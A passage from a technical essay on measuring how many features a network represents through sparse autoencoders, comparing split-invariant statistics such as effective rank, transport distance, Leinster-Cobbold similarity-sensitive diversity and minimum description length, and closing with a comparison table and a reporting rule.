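$$\sum_i p_i\, \varphi(u_i) ,$$

where $\varphi$ is any continuous function of direction. For example, $\varphi(u)$ could be the squared cosine similarity between $u$ and a probe direction for gender. If a latent that points exactly along the probe splits into two that lean away from it by 0.1 in opposite directions, their squared similarity is $1/1.01$, so this latent's part of the average falls by only 1%. The share of activation in latents with a similarity above 0.7 would not pass, because a tiny movement across the threshold can change it a lot. A weighted interpretability score isn't covered either, since the score depends on when a latent fires as well as on its direction.

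Effective rank passes if we weight the directions correctly. Gerasimov and colleagues computed it from a matrix with one unweighted column per latent, which suited their comparison of stable and unstable groups but is sensitive to splits. Two perpendicular latents have an effective rank of 2. If we split one of them exactly, the singular values go from 1 and 1 to 1 and $\sqrt{2}$, and the effective rank drops to 1.97. Multiplying column $i$ by $\sqrt{p_i}$ prevents this. The singular values are then the square roots of the eigenvalues of

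$$M = \sum_i p_i\, u_i u_i^\top ,$$

which is itself a weighted average of a continuous function. The square root in the weights matters, because weights of $p_i$ would put $p_i^2$ into this sum, and $p_i^2$ does not add up correctly over the pieces of a split.

Effective rank can undercount features because it cannot exceed the number of dimensions of the activation space. If a network represents 5,000 features in 768 dimensions, its effective rank is at most 768. Bereska and colleagues met the same limit when they tried to identify redundant latents from the eigenvalues of a co-occurrence matrix. They abandoned the method because it could not detect superposition beyond the number of neurons.

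Transport distance compares two dictionaries for the same layer. Imagine the activation of each dictionary as sand piled up at its latents' directions. The distance is the smallest average angle through which we have to move the sand to turn one arrangement into the other. If the dictionaries have directions $u_i$ and $v_j$ with shares $p_i$ and $r_j$, it is

$$\min_{\pi \geq 0} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, \angle(u_i, v_j), \qquad \sum_j \pi_{ij} = p_i, \quad \sum_i \pi_{ij} = r_j ,$$

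where $\pi_{ij}$ is the amount that moves from $u_i$ to $v_j$.

The transport distance between two dictionaries needs no matching rule or threshold, unlike the share of latents with a match. If every latent splits into two that keep its direction, the distance is zero. If the two lean away from the original by 0.5 on either side, the distance is at most 27 degrees. Gerasimov and colleagues mention a benchmark that already includes transport as a method for matching latents across seeds. The distance doesn't apply directly to two different models, because their directions lie in different spaces.

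### A count that allows for similarity

Unlike these statistics, the entropy-based number of effective features is a count, but it rises with every split because it treats all latents as entirely different from each other. Ecologists have the same problem when they measure species diversity. Most traditional indices rate a meadow with ten kinds of grass as equally diverse as a meadow with ten very different plants if the proportions are the same.

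Leinster and Cobbold correct this with a table of similarities $Z_{ij}$, from 0 for species with nothing in common to 1 for identical species. For each species $i$ they calculate

$$(Zp)_i = \sum_j Z_{ij}\, p_j ,$$

the average similarity between species $i$ and a randomly chosen individual. A species scores high on this if it is common or if its close relatives are. The diversity of the community is

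$${}^{q}D^Z = \Bigl( \sum_i p_i\, (Zp)_i^{\,q-1} \Bigr)^{1/(1-q)} ,$$

and as $q$ approaches 1 this becomes

$${}^{1}D^Z = \exp\Bigl( -\sum_i p_i \log (Zp)_i \Bigr) .$$

If different species have no similarity, $(Zp)_i = p_i$ and the measure reduces to the Hill numbers. A result of 18.2 means the community is slightly more diverse than one with 18 equally common, completely dissimilar species.

For an SAE, the species are latents and the $p_i$ are activation shares. Take two latents with perpendicular directions and shares of 1/2 each, and split the second exactly, which gives shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The entropy-based count rises from 2 to

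$$\exp\Bigl( \tfrac12 \log 2 + \tfrac12 \log 4 \Bigr) = 2^{3/2} \approx 2.83 .$$

If we measure similarity by direction, the two pieces have a similarity of 1. Then

$$(Zp)_1 = \tfrac12, \qquad (Zp)_2 = (Zp)_3 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12 ,$$

so the similarity-sensitive count is still 2, for every $q$. If the split is only nearly exact and the pieces have a similarity of 0.9, $(Zp)_2$ and $(Zp)_3$ are 0.475 and the count for $q = 1$ is 2.05.

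Leinster and Cobbold prove that, in general, the diversity doesn't change when species are reordered, when a species with no members is added, or when two identical species are merged. These properties correspond to our requirements on reordering, dead latents and exact splits, and using unit-length directions satisfies the requirement on rescaling. They also prove that the diversity is continuous in the shares for $q$ between 0 and infinity. At $q = 0$ it may jump when a new species appears, however rare, so $q = 0$ is best avoided.

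In their example, a community has three dissimilar species with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and new genetic evidence leads a taxonomist to divide the last one into two equally common species. For infinite $q$, where only the most dominant species matters, the traditional index doubles from 1.67 to 3.33. An index that accounts for a similarity of 0.9 between the two new species rises only to 1.75.

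The method also works when the boundaries between species are unclear, as with microbes. For $q = 2$, the formula reduces to one divided by the average similarity of two randomly drawn individuals. An SAE researcher could estimate this average by sampling pairs of latents in proportion to their activation shares, which avoids computing the similarity of every pair in a dictionary with millions of latents. Other fields have also adopted the index. For example, *The Leinster-Cobbold diversity index as a criterion for sub-clustering* (2025) uses it in an automatic procedure that repeatedly divides the most diverse cluster in a dataset.

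A related quantity is the largest diversity that a given list of species could have under any choice of shares. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, prove that this maximum is the same for every $q$ and that one set of shares attains it for every $q$. In a pond with one species of newt and two nearly identical species of frog, the maximizing shares are about 1/2 for the newt and 1/4 for each frog. Replacing the number of alive latents with this maximum would avoid counting near-copies twice. But the maximum ignores how much a latent is used, so a latent with almost no activation could raise it by a full unit, which violates continuity. The general algorithm for computing it also has to examine all $2^n$ subsets of $n$ species.

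### What counts as the same

The similarity-sensitive count is only as good as the similarities. Direction and firing are both natural choices, and they give different answers.

| Pair of latents | Similarity of direction | Similarity of firing |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1 | 1 |
| Pieces of an exact split | 1 | 0 |
| Perpendicular directions that always fire together in fixed proportion | 0 | 1 |

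If similarity is measured by firing, the pieces of the split latent in the example have zero similarity, so the count rises to 2.83 and the fourth requirement fails. Firing is still a reasonable measure for counting how many situations a dictionary distinguishes, because French news and French fiction are different situations. Direction is better for counting how many different things the SAE adds to the reconstruction.

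Leinster and Cobbold accept that there is no canonical measure of similarity. They argue that diversity is relative to a purpose. For example, two strains of malaria parasite look almost identical if we compare whole genomes, but may look very different if we compare the part that the immune system recognizes. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. In data on butterflies from the Ecuadorian rainforest, the canopy was at least as diverse as the understorey for every $q$ when all species counted as dissimilar. Leinster and Cobbold then gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, a value they admit was arbitrary. This made the understorey more diverse for all $q$ above about 1, because most butterflies in the canopy belonged to one genus.

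Even if we settle on direction, we still need a formula that turns angles into similarities. Consider three:

- the cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero;
- the squared cosine similarity;
- a graded threshold, which is 0 up to a cosine of 0.7 and then rises in a straight line to 1.

Suppose a layer has 768 dimensions and an SAE has a huge number of latents with random directions and equal shares. The cosine gives a count of only about 69, because two random directions have an average similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2\pi \cdot 768}$. The squared cosine gives 768, and the graded threshold gives a count close to the number of latents. For an SAE with 768 perpendicular latents, all three formulas give 768. The plain cosine is therefore a poor choice for networks in superposition, because many slight overlaps add up and make a richer dictionary look less diverse than a simpler one.

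The squared cosine has a different limitation. For $q = 2$, the count is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} p_i p_j (u_i \cdot u_j)^2} = \frac{1}{\operatorname{tr}(M^2)} = \frac{1}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2} ,$$

where $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix $M$ used for effective rank. This is the participation ratio, a standard measure of dimensionality, and it cannot exceed the number of dimensions. The squared cosine also treats opposite directions as identical, and SAEs do learn opposite pairs. Dorrell shows that, when the sparsity penalty is weak, an optimal SAE represents a single varying quantity with one latent if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, and with two opposite latents otherwise. Whether such a pair is one feature or two is a decision that the formula makes for us.

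The graded threshold avoids both limits. It also repairs the hypothetical comparison in which model A overtook model B as the dictionaries grew. Besides its 50 discrete features, model A had a continuous one that used a tenth of the dictionary. Suppose this feature is a circle, perpendicular to everything else, and has half of A's activation. Twenty evenly spaced latents on the circle count as 5.9 features and a hundred count as 6.0, because neighbouring latents are similar. Leinster and Cobbold give a formula for combining groups with nothing in common. For $q = 1$, groups with shares $w_k$ and diversities $D_k$ have the joint diversity

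$$\exp\Bigl( -\sum_k w_k \log w_k \Bigr) \prod_k D_k^{\,w_k} .$$

For model A, this gives 34 at a width of 200 and 35 at a width of 1,000, whereas the entropy-based count rose from 63 to 141. Model B's count is 80 throughout, so the order of the two models no longer changes with width.

The same circle would count as two features with the squared cosine and about three with the plain cosine. The number itself is a convention, so only its stability across widths is meaningful. Leinster and Cobbold recommend varying such conventions and plotting the result, for instance by setting $Z_{ij} = e^{-t\,\delta_{ij}}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is a distance, and varying $t$. A larger $t$ makes finer distinctions.

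### The price of more invariance

The requirements don't cover composition or changes of basis. Both can leave every reconstruction the same, so a good statistic should arguably be invariant to them too. None of the statistics above is completely invariant to them.

In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, with all nine combinations equally common, a dictionary of six latents and a dictionary of nine both reconstruct the data perfectly. All directions in the six-latent dictionary are perpendicular, while each latent in the nine-latent dictionary has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the four others that share its colour or shape.

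| Statistic | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Alive latents | 6 | 9 |
| Entropy-based count | 6 | 9 |
| Similarity-sensitive count, cosine | 6 | 3 |
| Similarity-sensitive count, squared cosine | 6 | 4.5 |
| Similarity-sensitive count, graded threshold | 6 | 9 |
| Weighted effective rank | 6 | 4.9 |

The statistics differ even on whether the number goes up or down. A change of basis can also affect them differently. For example, if four latents on a circle rotate by 45 degrees and the data are spread evenly, the similarity-sensitive count and the effective rank stay the same, but the transport distance between the old and new dictionaries is 45 degrees.

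We could require a statistic to have the same value for any two dictionaries with the same reconstructions. It would then be a function of the reconstructions alone. As the SAE improved, its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ would approach the original activation vector $x$, so in the limit we could compute the statistic from the activations without training an SAE. The effective rank of the activations and other measures of their dimension are statistics of this kind. They are legitimate facts about a model, but they don't measure how many features it has.

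The changes discussed so far may not connect every pair of dictionaries with the same reconstructions, so a useful statistic could exist between these extremes. It would have to ignore the difference between six latents and nine but still depend on the latents in some way. A more promising approach is to use a further principle to select one dictionary from those that reconstruct equally well.

### Description length

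Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose such a principle. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend in two parts. The first part lists the active latents and their strengths for each token, and the second is the decoder, which turns these lists back into approximate activations. We send the decoder only once, so its share of the cost becomes negligible for a large amount of text. The best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits while keeping the loss below a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

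$$\text{MDL}_\varepsilon = \min \{ \text{DL}(\text{SAE}) : \text{loss} < \varepsilon \} .$$

If each strength takes $B$ bits and the dictionary has $m$ latents, the description length per token is at most about

$$\text{L0} \times (B + \log_2 m) ,$$

since naming one latent out of $m$ takes $\log_2 m$ bits. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw numbers at 7 bits each takes 5,376.

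At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible input of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits. They appear to have multiplied the 7 bits by the 1,999 bits needed to name the latent, although their formula adds them. The sum is 2,006 bits, so the SAE's description is still shorter, but by much less. They acknowledge that the comparison also favours the SAE because it explains only 93% of the variance, while the two alternatives lose nothing.

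Needless splits increase description length but not the usual training loss. If every latent splits exactly in two, naming a latent takes one more bit, and the description length for GPT-2 rises from 1,405 to 1,470 bits. The description length of a particular SAE therefore fails the fourth requirement, but the minimum over all SAEs meets it, because adding an SAE with a longer description length cannot change the minimum. The other invariance requirements hold for the same reason.

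Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities on images of handwritten digits, all to the same reconstruction error. The shortest description came from an intermediate SAE whose latents looked like pen strokes. Latents in wider, sparser SAEs resembled whole digits, while those in narrower, denser SAEs represented small fragments. A person might also have chosen pen strokes, though digits are much simpler than text.

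Description length can also limit composition. Suppose two features each occur on 10% of inputs and their strengths are fixed, so we only need to send whether each is present. Separate latents, one per feature, take $2H(0.1) \approx 0.938$ bits per input, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. We could instead use three latents, one for the combination and one for each feature alone. If the features are independent, this takes $2H(0.09) + H(0.01) \approx 0.954$ bits, so separate latents are better. If they occur together on 5% of inputs, the three latents take only $3H(0.05) \approx 0.859$ bits and are better. L0 is lower with three latents in both cases, so a sparsity penalty would always favor them.

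This rule is sensible, but it doesn't always choose the simplest parts. For the coloured shapes, six latents take $6H(1/3) \approx 5.5$ bits and nine take $9H(1/9) \approx 4.5$, so the rule chooses the nine combinations. With ten colours and ten shapes, it chooses a hundred latents (8.1 bits) over twenty (9.4 bits). This happens because the code describes every latent separately and doesn't use the fact that each object has exactly one colour. A code that did would need $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits for either dictionary of coloured shapes, so the rule would not favour either one.

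Ayonrinde and colleagues describe latents separately because a person should be able to understand each one without knowing which others are active. They also discuss a more flexible code for hierarchies, which sends "animal" first and "bird" only if an animal is present. This code is never longer than the code for two exclusive latents, "bird" and "other animal", so changing the code can restore a general latent that a conventional SAE would split. The minimum therefore depends on the chosen code and on how often features occur together in the chosen text. It also depends on the tolerance.

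Finding the minimum takes a lot of compute because it requires a sweep over many SAEs, and even the sweep gives only an upper bound. Later work has kept the link to compression but not the search for a minimum. Bereska and colleagues present their entropy-based count as an extension of this approach, but they calculate it from a single SAE, where splitting raises it. Searching for the minimum would remove that problem but require many more training runs.

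### Which statistics pass

The table combines the requirements on reordering, rescaling and dead latents in one column. "Untested" means that the definition doesn't settle whether the statistic meets the requirement, and that finding out would take SAEs of several widths, trained on several models.

| Statistic | Reordering, rescaling, dead latents | Exact splits | Nearly exact splits | Same order across widths | Responds to new information |
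|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive latents | Yes | No | No | Can fail | Yes |
| Stable latents | Yes | No | No | Failed for GPT-2 and Pythia, at equal width | Yes |
| L0 | Yes | Yes | No | Usually set by the researcher | Not reliably |
| Plain average over alive latents | Yes | No | No | Can fail | Usually |
| Entropy-based count | Yes | No | No | Can fail | Yes |
| Weighted average of a continuous function of direction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untested | Depends on the function |
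| Weighted effective rank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untested | Only up to the number of dimensions |
| Transport distance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untested | Yes |
| Similarity-sensitive count, by direction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untested | Depends on the similarity |
| Minimum description length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untested | Only through the tolerance |

The similarity-sensitive count with a graded threshold is the best candidate in the table for counting features. It needs only one SAE per measurement, and its criterion for treating latents as the same is explicit. Its main risk is that an SAE may split a feature into latents that differ by more than the threshold allows. If a wider dictionary divides San Francisco into eleven latents with widely different directions, the count will rise, but the count alone isn't enough to tell whether the model distinguishes eleven things or the SAE has combined the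 city with ten others.

Many published figures come from statistics in the upper half of the table, and researchers will sometimes need one of these because no better statistic answers their question. In that case, a short reporting rule would let readers judge how much of the figure is due to the dictionary:

- Give the value at three or more widths. Two widths fix a slope but cannot show whether the slope is changing.
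- Train several seeds at each width, and report the spread.
- Plot the growth curve, with the statistic against both width and reconstruction error.
- State an order between two models only for the range in which their curves stay apart by more than the spread between seeds. If the curves cross, report where.

Using three widths and three seeds for each of two models means training 18 SAEs instead of two. That is feasible for a small model but takes a lot of compute for a large one. A researcher without enough compute can still publish the single value, with the width and reconstruction error, as a description of the dictionary it came from.
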